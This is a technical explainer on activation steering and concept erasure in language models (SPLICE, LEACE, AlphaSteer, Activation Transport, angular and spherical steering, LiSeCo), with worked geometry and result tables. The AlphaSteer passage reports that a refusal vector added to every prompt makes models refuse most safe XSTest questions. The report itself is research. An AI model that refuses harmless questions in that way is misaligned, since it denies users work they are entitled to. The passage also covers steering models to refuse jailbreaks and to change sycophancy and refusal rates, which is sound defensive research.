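Let z be the label of the property to remove, such as politeness, and y the label of the content to protect, such as whether an email is about business. SPLICE (renamed SPLINCE in the version that Holstege and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference) looks for a matrix P that satisfies

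PΣxz = 0 and PΣxy = Σxy

The condition on z, which LEACE also imposes, removes all linear information about the property. The condition on y requires the activations to vary with the content label exactly as they did before. Among the matrices that satisfy both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the activations least.

P is a projection, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Its kernel is the set of vectors it sends to zero, and its range is the set of vectors it can produce. A projection does not change vectors already in its range. SPLICE therefore puts the property in the kernel and the content in the range, whereas LEACE fixes only the kernel and uses the least-change criterion to choose the range.

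Take activations with two entries, already whitened and centred on zero. Let the property direction be (1, 0) and the content direction (0.6, 0.8). LEACE sets the first entry to zero, which leaves (0, 0.8) of the content. SPLICE uses

P = [[0, 0.75], [0, 1]]

This matrix sends (1, 0) to zero and (0.6, 0.8) to itself. LEACE and SPLICE both move an activation horizontally, LEACE to the vertical axis and SPLICE to the line through the content direction.

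The earlier formula for erasing a property, f(x) = x − (g·(x − m))s, describes both LEACE and SPLICE. The vector s is the property direction, and the score g·(x − m) sets how much of it to subtract. LEACE uses g = (1, 0), so it computes the score from the first entry alone, although the content affects that entry too. SPLICE uses g = (1, −0.75), which subtracts enough of the second entry to cancel the content's influence on the score. In general, SPLICE also requires g·Σxy = 0, so that the score is uncorrelated with the content label.

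MidSteer's map has the same form, so an engineer could add this requirement to it. Gaintseva and colleagues cite SPLICE as a method for erasing under constraints and note that it does not handle switching.

### What protection costs

Excluding the content from the score makes the score noisier. In the example, the variance of g·x rises from 1 to 1 + 0.75² = 1.56, and the mean squared distortion rises with it. For one yes-or-no property and one protected label, the mean squared distortion is always 1/sin²θ times LEACE's, where θ is the angle between the two directions after whitening.

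| Angle between property and content | Share of the content direction's length that LEACE keeps | SPLICE's squared change relative to LEACE's |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 100% | 1 |
| 53° (the example) | 80% | 1.56 |
| 30° | 50% | 4 |
| 10° | 17% | 33 |
| 0° | 0% | impossible |

Protection is thus hardest where LEACE does the most damage. At 0°, the two conditions contradict each other, because the matrix would have to map the same vector both to zero and to itself. At 10°, a solution exists, but the 0.75 in the matrix becomes 5.7, so any variation in the second entry reappears in the first almost six times as large. Small errors in estimating the directions grow in the same way.

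The cosine of θ is the correlation between the best linear prediction of the property and the best linear prediction of the content. Among the most biased tweets in Singh and colleagues' experiment, 95 percent of the African-American English tweets were positive. If 95 percent of the other tweets were negative, dialect and sentiment would have a correlation of 0.9. If the activations also predicted both perfectly, protecting sentiment while removing dialect would make the squared change about 5.3 times as large.

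### Why a retrained classifier gains nothing

SPLICE doesn't keep more information than LEACE. In the example, LEACE turns an activation (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), and SPLICE turns it into (0.75x₂, x₂). Both results depend only on x₂, so anyone who has one can compute the other.

Holstege and colleagues prove that, for any two projections with the same kernel, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions whichever projection is used. The retrained weights compensate for the difference between the projections. Regularisation can favour SPLICE because it penalises large weights, and a classifier needs larger weights to use content that LEACE has shrunk.

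*Erasing the Wrong Thing* tested the theorem on chest X-rays, where the property to remove was the presence of a chest tube and the content to keep was a collapsed lung. The results agreed with the theorem. LEACE lowered the score of a retrained linear detector of collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SPLICE preserves the covariance with the diagnosis, but its results for retrained linear classifiers differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009, so preserving that covariance barely helped newly trained detectors.

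Steering is different because it doesn't retrain the language model, so the later layers still read the content with the weights they had before the edit. If one of these layers uses the weights (0.6, 0.8), the content direction scores 1 before the edit, 0.64 after LEACE and 1 after SPLICE. The choice of range therefore matters for a frozen model, and this is the main reason to think that SPLICE could help with steering.

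### Removing stereotypes and keeping facts

Holstege and colleagues tested this on frozen language models with sentences about professions. Nurses are associated with women by stereotype, while a waitress is a woman by definition. They tried to remove the models' reliance on the stereotype while keeping their reliance on the definition. They measured each kind of reliance as a multiplier on the odds of the next word's gender, where 1 means no effect.

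On Llama 2 7B, SPLICE lowered the stereotype multiplier from 3.59 to 0.79 and raised the factual multiplier from 15.71 to 24.27. LEACE lowered the factual multiplier to 12.14.

I don't think 24.27 means better-than-perfect preservation, and it certainly doesn't under the report's definition of content preservation.

Steering also changes a model if it makes the model rely on the fact far more than before. SPLICE raised the factual multiplier by a factor of 1.54, and LEACE lowered it by a factor of 1.29, so LEACE stayed closer to the unsteered model on this measure.

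The rise probably follows from the constraint itself. Suppose the log odds depend on two standardised scores, with a coefficient of 1 for stereotype and 2 for fact, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance between the log odds and the fact is then 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. SPLICE has to keep that figure while bringing the covariance with the stereotype to zero. The only coefficients that do both are 3.33 for fact and −1.67 for stereotype. Exact preservation of the covariance therefore strengthens the reliance on the fact and pushes the stereotype past zero into reverse, and the measured multipliers moved in those same two directions. (The calculation is exact only if the log odds are a linear function of the edited activations.)

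As Holstege and colleagues applied SPLICE to more layers, accuracy fell on WinoBias, a test of whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. When they edited the last nine layers, the factual multiplier reached 78.17, which is hard to call preservation. SPLICE guarantees a covariance only at the layer it edits. Later layers are nonlinear, and the two conditions don't constrain how those layers transform the edited activations.

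### The property survives within each kind of content

The reversed stereotype is an instance of a general limit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that if a yes-or-no property and a yes-or-no content label are associated, no map can remove the property's overall linear trace, keep a linear trace of the content, and also hide the property within both content classes. The covariance with the property is the sum of a part from differences within the classes and a part from the difference between them. Keeping the content keeps the between-class part, so the total can be zero only if the within-class part is equally large and has the opposite sign.

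In the email example, when SPLICE makes polite and impolite emails look alike on average, they must still differ within the business emails, the personal emails, or both.

An alternative called TC-LEACE removes the property within each class but keeps the average difference between classes. Business emails could remain politer on average, but a linear classifier could not detect politeness among business emails or among personal ones. On the chest X-rays, the retrained detector scored 0.865 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.731 after LEACE, and an attacker who knew the diagnosis could detect the tubes about equally well after either method. These were image embeddings, so the result is only weak evidence about generated text.

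In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) try to reduce the overlap between the unwanted concept and the task before erasing anything. They learn a transformation that separates the two, then apply an existing erasure method. On the group of examples that the classifier handled worst, this raised accuracy by 21.89 points on average, with a similar amount of the concept left behind. If the same step worked inside a language model, it would widen the angle θ and reduce the trade-off involved in protection, but the later layers would have to work with the transformed activations.

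### Leaving chosen activations where they are

SPLICE preserves an average over a whole collection, but individual activations can still move a long way. A null-space constraint protects individual activations. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses one to make chat models refuse jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) without making them refuse harmless questions. AlphaSteer adds a property, refusal, while the other methods remove one, but the problem of side effects is the same.

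The map is h′ = h + λΔh, where λ is the steering strength. The matrix Δ should give zero for every harmless prompt and the refusal vector r for every malicious one. Sheng and colleagues build it in three steps:

1. They record the last-token activations of about 14,000 harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H.
2. They compute the eigenvectors of HHᵀ and keep those with the smallest eigenvalues. These are the directions in which harmless activations have almost no extent. With the kept eigenvectors as the columns of U, the matrix P = UUᵀ projects onto them.
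3. They set Δ = BP and fit B by regularised least squares, so that Δh comes close to r on 2,000 malicious prompts.

Since P sends the harmless activations to roughly zero, Δ does too, whatever B turns out to be. And since the target r is the same for every malicious prompt, the solution simplifies to

Δh = (g·h)r

where g lies in the kept directions. AlphaSteer therefore has the same structure as LEACE and SPLICE: it moves every activation along one direction, by an amount that a linear score determines. If harmless activations always had a third entry of 0 and malicious ones a third entry of 1, the score would simply be the third entry. A new harmless prompt with 0.2 there would receive a fifth of the refusal vector.

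That last case matters because the null space is only approximate. Activations from 14,000 prompts almost certainly vary at least a little in all 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, so there is no exact null space. Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60 percent of the eigenvalues as zero. On harmless test prompts, the other 40 percent of directions accounted for between 95.9 and 99.3 percent of the activations' squared length, depending on the layer. The remaining 4.1 percent in the worst layer corresponds to about a fifth of the vector's length.

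The table compares AlphaSteer with adding the same refusal vector to every prompt. XSTest consists of safe questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. In AlpacaEval, an automatic judge compares answers to general questions with reference answers. The unsteered models score 50 on it. GSM8K contains school maths problems. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K correct |
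|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 48.0 | 92.4 | 50.0 | 81 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100.0 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 65 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 48.1 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unsteered | 20.6 | 97.2 | 50.0 | 96 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100.0 | 71.6 | 4.5 | 1 |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 48.1 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B, unsteered | 24.7 | 82.0 | 50.0 | 79 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 99.4 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
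| AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 79.2 | 48.5 | 79 |

AlphaSteer produces slightly fewer refusals than the plain vector but avoids nearly all of the damage that the plain vector causes. The GSM8K scores come from only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

The protection depends on how well the harmless prompts used for fitting cover what users will ask. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of collateral damage that includes AlphaSteer, describes the steering term as vanishing for harmless prompts whose activations lie in the span of those from the fitting prompts. Cutting the harmless prompts from 14,000 to 3,000 lowered Llama's average over the four capability tests from 67.3 to 52.85. The protection can still extend to subjects missing from the fitting prompts. When Sheng and colleagues left out all the maths prompts, Llama's GSM8K score stayed at 84, Gemma's fell from 79 to 78 and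 Qwen's fell from 95 to 91.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports less favourable results for AlphaSteer, with a worse trade-off between steering and capability on three models, especially on Qwen2.5 7B. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the constraint to models that take images as well as text.

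SPLICE and AlphaSteer both require someone to decide in advance what to protect. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, avoid this by penalizing changes along each direction based on the average squared size of the activations along it. This favors changes along directions that the model uses little. The method protects nothing completely, but it doesn't depend on a list of labels or prompts, and Nguyen and colleagues report less damage on unrelated tasks than with methods that weight all directions equally.

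### The missing test on open-ended text

The main experiments on SPLICE and AlphaSteer don't measure how often steered answers keep the meaning of unsteered ones. Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on next-word odds, pronouns and classification, not on whole generated answers. AlphaSteer's AlpacaEval scores come closer, since the judge reads full answers to general questions, but a win rate measures which answer the judge prefers, not whether the two answers mean the same. Sheng and colleagues also show a harmless example, a question about wrapping a present, where the steered and unsteered answers start with the same words.

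Such a test would be easy to run for AlphaSteer because Sheng and colleagues use greedy decoding, so any difference from the unsteered answer comes from the steering. They could count the harmless prompts whose answers stay identical and have people or a judge compare the rest.

Steering results on short answers are a poor predictor of results on open-ended generation. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) took steering vectors that worked on multiple-choice questions and applied them to open-ended generation by plain addition. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, still moved in the intended direction, falling from 2.29 to 1.35 under negative steering and rising to 2.77 under positive steering. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 under negative steering, but positive steering also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 under steering in either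 direction. In 12 of 288 sets of matched responses, at least one response never ended.

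## Keeping steered activations close to those the model normally produces

SPLICE and AlphaSteer protect content specified in advance, but neither limits how unusual a steered activation may become. The later layers of a model learned only from activations that the earlier layers computed from real text, so training did not prepare them for very different ones. In the earlier example, adding the steering vector (3, 4) five times to the negative review (1, 3) gives (16, 23), which is far beyond even the positive reviews and so out of distribution. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, argue that a constant shift can push activations out of distribution, and that this may weaken both the steering and the model's general performance.

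### Unusual in what sense?

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, with probability one, no prompt produces the same activation as steering does, so nearly every steered activation is unnatural in the strictest sense. There are only finitely many prompts up to a model's maximum length, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered activation almost never lands exactly on one. Someone could choose a steering vector that makes one token's activation match a natural one, but the next token's would then almost surely differ.

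The proof doesn't explain why steering damages text, because it also applies to a shift too small to change the text. If unnatural activations cause the damage, the damage must depend on how far they are from natural ones, and in which direction.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering by assuming that natural activations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, and that the network's abilities decline as steering moves activations away from it. Because this decline is assumed, the model isn't evidence that it occurs. Some methods try to learn the surface. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) replaces the straight shift with a path along a surface recovered from data, and *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) uses a diffusion model to pull steered activations back towards natural ones. Simpler methods constrain the distribution of each entry, the distance from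 the target texts, or the activation's length, which are easier to compute.

### Matching the distribution of each entry

Activation Transport, a method by Rodríguez and colleagues, is designed to give the steered activations the same distribution as those of the target texts. It fits a separate one-dimensional map to each entry of the activation, whereas MiMiC, the optimal transport map between Gaussians, needs a full covariance matrix. For an activation with 2,304 entries, the linear version of Activation Transport needs only 2,304 slopes and 2,304 offsets.

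To fit one entry, the linear version records its value on n source texts and n target texts, averaging over the tokens of each text. It sorts both lists and fits a straight line from the sorted source values a to the sorted target values b:

ω = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)²

β = b̄ − ωā

The map is then T(a) = ωa + β. Sorting both sets of values pairs the smallest source value with the smallest target value, and so on. In one dimension, this pairing minimizes the total squared distance between paired values.

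Suppose an entry has the values 3, 1 and 2 on toxic texts and 14, 10 and 12 on harmless ones. After sorting, the slope is 2 and the offset is 8, so the toxic values become 10, 12 and 14, which are exactly the harmless values. Adding the difference of means would give 11, 12 and 13, which have the same average as the harmless values but half the spread.

The slope of the fitted line equals the slope of the Gaussian map (the ratio of the two standard deviations) times the correlation between the sorted lists. The two maps therefore agree when the two groups' distributions have the same shape. Otherwise the fitted line is a little flatter.

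Stretching and shifting each entry separately can't change how strongly two entries correlate. Suppose two entries rise and fall together in harmless texts but vary independently in toxic ones. After the map, each entry has a value typical of harmless texts, but an activation may still combine a high value of one with a low value of the other, a combination that no harmless text produces. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that treating entries as independent is a simplification, made to save computation and memory.

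They also fit the maps layer by layer, so that each layer's map accounts for the changes made in earlier layers. When the aim is to reduce a property, they leave values outside the observed source range unchanged, because a line fitted to a few hundred texts is least reliable there. With this restriction the map is no longer affine, so an engineer can't fold it into the model's weights, which is possible with the unrestricted version. A strength λ blends the old value a with the new value T(a), giving (1 − λ)a + λT(a), so λ = 1 applies the full map.

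### What distribution matching gains over a plain shift

Rodríguez and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They also tested a version that only shifts the mean of each entry, also fitted layer by layer. They used a classifier to score the toxicity of the continuations and measured the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences. Both methods did best at λ = 1.

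| Model and method | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unsteered | 4.17 | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Mean shift | 0.54 | 14.21 | 51.6 |
| Linear map | 0.56 | 14.79 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, unsteered | 5.80 | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Mean shift | 1.38 | 9.56 | 64.7 |
| Linear map | 1.35 | 9.56 | 64.5 |

Both versions cut toxicity by a factor of four to eight with modest side effects. But matching the spread as well as the mean gave no benefit here, and on Gemma it raised perplexity slightly more than shifting the mean alone. If out-of-distribution values were the main source of damage, shifting the mean alone should have done worse.

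The linear map did a little better than the mean shift at making the models choose true answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Gemma, it raised accuracy from 21.1 to 26.0 percent, while the mean shift raised it to 25.1 percent. On Llama, the linear map reached 33.2 percent and the mean shift 32.9 percent, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. The linear map also kept the detoxified text more varied. Self-BLEU, which rises as generated texts repeat one another's wording, was 0.130 without steering, 0.134 with the linear map and 0.140 with the mean shift.

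The linear map's clearest advantage is that its best strength is predictable. Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma towards seven concepts, such as football and clouds. With the linear map, the concept appeared most often near λ = 1, where a judge model detected it in 87 percent of sentences for the median concept. Beyond that, the concept became rarer and the perplexity of the text rose quickly. With the mean shift, the concept appeared most often at about λ = 2.5. ITI, another additive method, did about as well as the linear map once its strength was set to 5, so the linear map's benefit is that it avoids a search for the right strength.

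Singh and colleagues suspected that fitting maps on final tokens and applying them to every token had hurt their results in the GPT-2 detoxification study. In a smaller experiment on Gemma, Rodríguez and colleagues compared fitting on the last token with fitting on the average over all tokens. Using only the last token lowered toxicity to 0.47 percent but also lowered MMLU accuracy from 53.1 to 48.5 percent. Averaging over all tokens gave 0.70 percent toxicity and 51.9 percent MMLU accuracy. The choice of which activations to treat as normal therefore affected the model's abilities far more than the choice between a shift and a linear map.

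Many of the same researchers later developed LinEAS, which learns the maps for all layers together by comparing whole distributions. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that 32 samples are enough to train it.

### Steering as far as the target range allows

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary steering vector but changes its strength for each token. The method measures how far an activation is from the activations of texts with the desired behaviour, then steers as strongly as possible without pushing the activation outside the normal range for those texts.

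The distance has to allow for the fact that activations vary more in some directions than others. The Mahalanobis distance does this:

d(x) = √((x − μ′)ᵀ Σ′⁻¹ (x − μ′))

Here μ′ and Σ′ are the average and covariance of the target activations. With a single dimension, d is simply the number of standard deviations from the average. Distances and covariances are hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, so Vogels and colleagues first project the activations onto the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) that account for 40 percent of the variance. The limit ε is the distance within which 95 percent of the target activations lie. For each activation h and steering vector v, the rule is

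choose the largest α for which d(h + αv) ≤ ε

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in α, and the method uses the larger root. If no α brings the activation within the limit, it uses the α that comes closest.

For example, one dimension might have a target average of 10, a standard deviation of 1 and a limit of 2. If the source average is 4, the steering vector is 6. An activation at 4 gets α = 1.33, one at 10 gets 0.33, and one at 13 gets −0.17. All three end up at 12, the far edge of the target range.

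This rule is almost the opposite of a least-change method, because it applies the strongest steering that still looks normal. It moves even an activation that is already at the target average to the edge of the normal range. The steered activation also has to look normal only in the directions that the projection keeps, so the other 60 percent of the variance is unconstrained.

Vogels and colleagues tested the rule on six models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. In the open-ended tests, GPT-4.1 judged whether answers showed the target behaviour. The control score is the share of failures that steering corrects. If steering makes things worse, the score is negative, and its size is the share of successes that steering spoils. MERA steers only when the output of a linear probe crosses a threshold. The ranks, of which 1 is the best, are averages over three datasets and six models. The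 last two columns give the averages for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Control rank | Perplexity rank | Control score, Llama | Perplexity, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 1.39 | 2.72 | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| MERA | 2.39 | 3.44 | −0.06 | 11.93 |
| Steering vector, α = 1.5 | 3.00 | 2.39 | 0.36 | 4.48 |
| Steering vector, α = 1 | 2.83 | 2.06 | 0.33 | 4.13 |

In-Distribution Steering gave the best control and avoided MERA's collapses, such as an answer that just repeated the word "here". It ranked third of four on perplexity, although the gap to the plain vector was small.

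These results don't show that staying in range caused the improvement, because the plain vector may have been too weak. On Gemma 2 2B, the average strength over all layers and tokens was 0.08 for the plain vector at α = 1 and between 0.12 and 0.33 for In-Distribution Steering, depending on the dataset. Vogels and colleagues tried no α above 1.5. In the tests of changing whether models refuse harmful requests, the plain vector at α = 1 almost matched In-Distribution Steering on control (average rank 1.67 against 1.50) and ranked much better on perplexity (1.17 against 2.50).

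A direct test would loosen the limit ε and check whether the text deteriorates. Vogels and colleagues varied the limit and found that a looser one gave slightly better control, but they report no perplexity for that experiment. So the rule is a sensible way to choose a strength automatically, but there is no proof yet that the model's behavior changes at the 95 percent boundary.

### Keeping the length

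A third constraint concerns the activation's norm (its length as a vector), which usually changes when a steering vector is added. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that an activation's direction matters more than its norm, because most current models apply RMSNorm before each attention and feedforward layer. RMSNorm divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries, so the next layer's input depends only on the activation's direction.

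Their method rotates activations within a fixed plane. One axis of the plane is the steering direction and the other is the main way in which that direction varies between layers. Everything perpendicular to the plane stays as it was, which protects unrelated content, but it also limits the steering. If the part of an activation inside the plane has length 3 and the whole has length 10, no rotation can raise its alignment with the steering direction above 0.3. (Alignment here means the cosine of the angle between them.)

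Preserving the norm of the activations was not enough to keep the text coherent. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at every angle, but two 3-billion-parameter models often did not. Rotating only the activations that already pointed partly in the steering direction largely fixed this.

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, drop the fixed plane and turn each activation directly towards the steering direction. Let ĥ be the activation h rescaled to length one, μ the steering direction, also of length one, and θ the angle between them. With t running from 0 (no change) to 1 (a full turn), the steered activation is

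h′ = ‖h‖ · [sin((1 − t)θ) ĥ + sin(tθ) μ] / sin θ

This formula follows the shortest arc on the sphere and then restores the original norm. It is not an affine map, because an affine map always sends the midpoint of two activations to the midpoint of their images. A full turn towards (1, 0) sends both (3, 4) and (3, −4) to (5, 0) but leaves their midpoint, (3, 0), unchanged. The least-change formulas for LEACE and MiMiC therefore do not apply to it.

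On TruthfulQA, spherical steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's multiple-choice accuracy from 34.2 to 50.0 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for a plain steering vector. A combined score for truthful and informative open-ended answers rose from 48.2 to 54.6, compared with 49.7 for the vector. But You and colleagues also used a gate that rotates an activation only when it leans towards false answers, and the plain vector had no gate. In a separate test on Qwen, rotation without the gate sharply damaged open-ended answers at high strengths. When ungated rotation and addition caused the same loss of variety in the activations, rotation's multiple-choice accuracy was still 8 to 10 points higher. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) likewise found that a rotation defended better against harmful prompts than a matched additive update.

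Strong rotation can make answers uninformative even though it leaves the norm of the activations unchanged. When You and colleagues raised the maximum turn from 0.5 to 1 on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of truthful answers rose from 59 to 97 percent, but the share of informative answers fell from 92 to 12 percent. Both can happen together because an answer that contains almost no information is rarely false.

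### The same angle with different lengths

These comparisons change several things together. An activation can reach the same alignment by addition or by rotation, and the results then differ only in length. Take an activation with norm 10 and alignment 0.1. It has a component of 1 along the steering direction and one of 9.95 perpendicular to it, which holds everything else. To raise the alignment from c to γ by addition, the amount to add is

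α = r(γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

where r is the norm. For a target of 0.7, this gives α = 8.75.

| Activation | Norm | Along the direction | Perpendicular to it | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 10.0 | 1.00 | 9.95 | 0 |
| Nearest activation with alignment 0.7 | 7.8 | 5.46 | 5.57 | 6.25 |
| Rotation | 10.0 | 7.00 | 7.14 | 6.62 |
| Rotation, then 20% longer | 12.0 | 8.40 | 8.57 | 7.53 |
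| Addition | 13.9 | 9.75 | 9.95 | 8.75 |

Addition lengthens the activation but leaves the part perpendicular to the steering direction unchanged. Rotation keeps the norm the same by shrinking that part by 28 percent. Constrained steering usually minimises the squared distance moved, which favours the nearest activation, and this shrinks the perpendicular part even more.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested which of these options does the least damage. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and, twice, sentiment. They compared six methods:

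| Method | Keeps each token's norm | Gives every token the same alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | no | no |
| Addition, then restoring the norm | yes | no |
| Addition with α chosen for each token | no | yes |
| Spherical steering to a set alignment | yes | yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | yes | no |
| Spherical steering, then scaling the norm by β | only at β = 1 | yes |

For the methods that don't set each token's alignment, they chose a strength that gave the right alignment on average.

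### Where the property is, and what the norm does

Before steering, Aparin and Gaintseva checked whether the norm carries information about the property. They trained linear classifiers, or probes, on the raw activations, on activations rescaled to length one, and on the norm alone. For sentiment in short film reviews, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached accuracies of 92.5, 92.4 and 53.4 percent respectively. Across all models and datasets, rescaling changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points, and probes on the norm alone scored between 45 and 58 percent, close to chance. The properties are therefore encoded in the direction of the activations, as the advocates of rotation assumed.

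Keeping the norm fixed isn't necessarily best. Aparin and Gaintseva held the alignment constant and scaled the norm by β. They measured the ratio of the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia text to the unsteered model's, and the percentage-point change in the target property's score.

| Target alignment | Perplexity, norm 10% smaller | Perplexity, norm unchanged | Perplexity, norm 20% larger | Property score, norm unchanged | Property score, norm 20% larger |
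|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, increasing the activation's norm by 20 percent lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, and did so in every run. Property scores differed by at most about 2.5 points across the tested norms. Preserving the norm exactly is therefore the wrong constraint for strong steering. Minimizing the squared change is also wrong, because it would shorten the activation, and shortening it made perplexity worse.

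However, the improvement comes where it is least useful, because a model whose perplexity is 83.5 times its normal value is still broken, although 151.8 times is worse. At a target of 0.3, which already brings most of the gain in the property score, changing the norm makes almost no difference.

### Why might a longer activation help?

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's norm partly sets how much information a token can carry. If a strong steering component has to fit within the original norm, less room remains for information about the context, and increasing the norm restores some of that room. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

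Taken literally, this explanation has a problem, because RMSNorm removes the activation's length before the next layer processes it. That layer receives the same input whether the norm is 10 or 12, and the steering component makes up the same share of it. The length can matter only when the layer adds its output back to the residual stream, because adding a vector of a given size changes the direction of a longer activation less. Another possible explanation, which would also fit the results, is that later layers output nonsense in response to a heavily steered activation, and a longer activation gives the original content more weight relative to that nonsense.

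A related experiment shows that the perpendicular part of an activation affects perplexity even when the norm and the alignment with the target property are fixed. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned the perpendicular part by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, perplexity rose by 22 or 23 percent on average, and by up to 43 percent when they turned it towards directions in which activations vary a lot.

Plain addition and addition followed by restoring the norm gave very similar results. This is more puzzling, because if the norm matters so much, restoring it should do harm. Rotation by a fixed angle also keeps the norm, but at high strengths it had much higher perplexity than either. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that how the steering is spread over tokens matters more than whether it keeps the norm.

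The first token of a prompt may be part of the reason. In Llama and Qwen models its activation is often extremely long, because many attention heads direct their surplus attention to it. Adding a fixed vector hardly changes the direction of such a long activation, but rotating it by a fixed angle turns it as much as any other. If rotation disrupts this token, it could harm the predictions for all the others. The study doesn't examine the first token separately, so this is a guess.

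Aparin and Gaintseva also steered at only one layer, three quarters of the way through each model, and used only one random seed and two splits of the data. In the scaling experiment, they increased the norm by at most 20 percent, so the best norm at high strengths could be larger than any they tried.

### How far to turn matters more than how long to be

Exact norm preservation has the weakest support of the constraints tested here. It makes little difference when steering is gentle and makes results worse when steering is strong. Matching the distribution of each activation entry makes the steering strength easier to set, but a mean shift detoxified text just as well. Staying within the target's range gave the best control in Vogels and colleagues' tests, though probably partly because it steered more strongly.

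The best-supported constraint is a limit on how far steering turns the activation. With the norm unchanged, raising the target alignment from 0.3 to 0.7 made perplexity almost 90 times higher. None of the norm changes that Aparin and Gaintseva tried altered perplexity by more than a factor of about three. An engineer using a plain steering vector can apply such a limit by computing the alignment after adding the vector and reducing α where the alignment is too high. The right limit will differ between models and layers, and perplexity alone isn't enough to choose it, because none of these experiments checked whether steered answers kept the meaning of the unsteered ones.

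## Correcting only the tokens that need it

A limit on alignment keeps steering from turning an activation too far, but it doesn't determine whether the activation needs steering. When a model is already writing an honest sentence, pushing every token further towards honesty gains little and can damage the text. Several methods therefore apply an affine map only to activations on one side of a threshold. In an early example from 2024, Singh and colleagues steered GPT-2's activations only if they were closer to the toxic average than to the harmless one.

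### The nearest allowed activation

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, describe Linear Semantic Control, which moves an activation into an allowed region by the shortest route. For each layer, they train a linear probe that predicts a score for the text, such as the probability that it is toxic, from the activation x. The predicted score is σ(w·x), where w holds the probe's weights and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The user chooses the highest score to allow, p. If θ is the change to the activation, the problem is

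minimise ‖θ‖² subject to σ(w·(x + θ)) ≤ p

Unlike the conditions for LEACE and MiMiC, this one has to hold for every single activation.

The solution takes only a few steps. Undoing σ turns the condition into w·(x + θ) ≤ c, where c = ln(p/(1 − p)). If x already satisfies this, the best θ is zero. If it doesn't, split θ into a part along w and a part perpendicular to w. The perpendicular part has no effect on the score and only makes θ longer, so it should be zero. The part along w should be just long enough to reach the limit:

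θ = ((c − w·x) / ‖w‖²) w

The same formula works for a lower limit or a range. The map is the identity on the allowed side and affine on the disallowed side, with matrix I − wwᵀ/‖w‖² and offset cw/‖w‖².

In the earlier review example, suppose the sentiment score along (0.6, 0.8) must be at least 5.3, the score of the overall average. The negative review (1, 3) scores 3.0, so LiSeCo moves it to (2.38, 4.84), which raises its score by 2.3. Projecting out the sentiment direction sent it to the same point. But projection also moved the positive review (4, 6), which LiSeCo leaves unchanged because it already scores 7.2.

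### A guarantee about activations

After the correction, every activation at a controlled layer has an allowed probe score. Adding a fixed vector offers no such guarantee.

The guarantee covers the activation's position as measured by the probe, not the generated text. For the text to comply, the probe has to agree with the final evaluation of the text, and Cheng and Amo Alonso call their assumption about this agreement "rather strict". Their probes were about 90 percent accurate on toxicity and 80 percent on sentiment. The probes were also trained on the last token of complete texts, whereas LiSeCo applies them to unfinished ones.

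The total change isn't necessarily the smallest possible either. A correction at one layer alters the next layer's input, so ideally one would choose the corrections for all layers together. The layers are too nonlinear for an exact solution, so LiSeCo computes the smallest correction at each layer separately.

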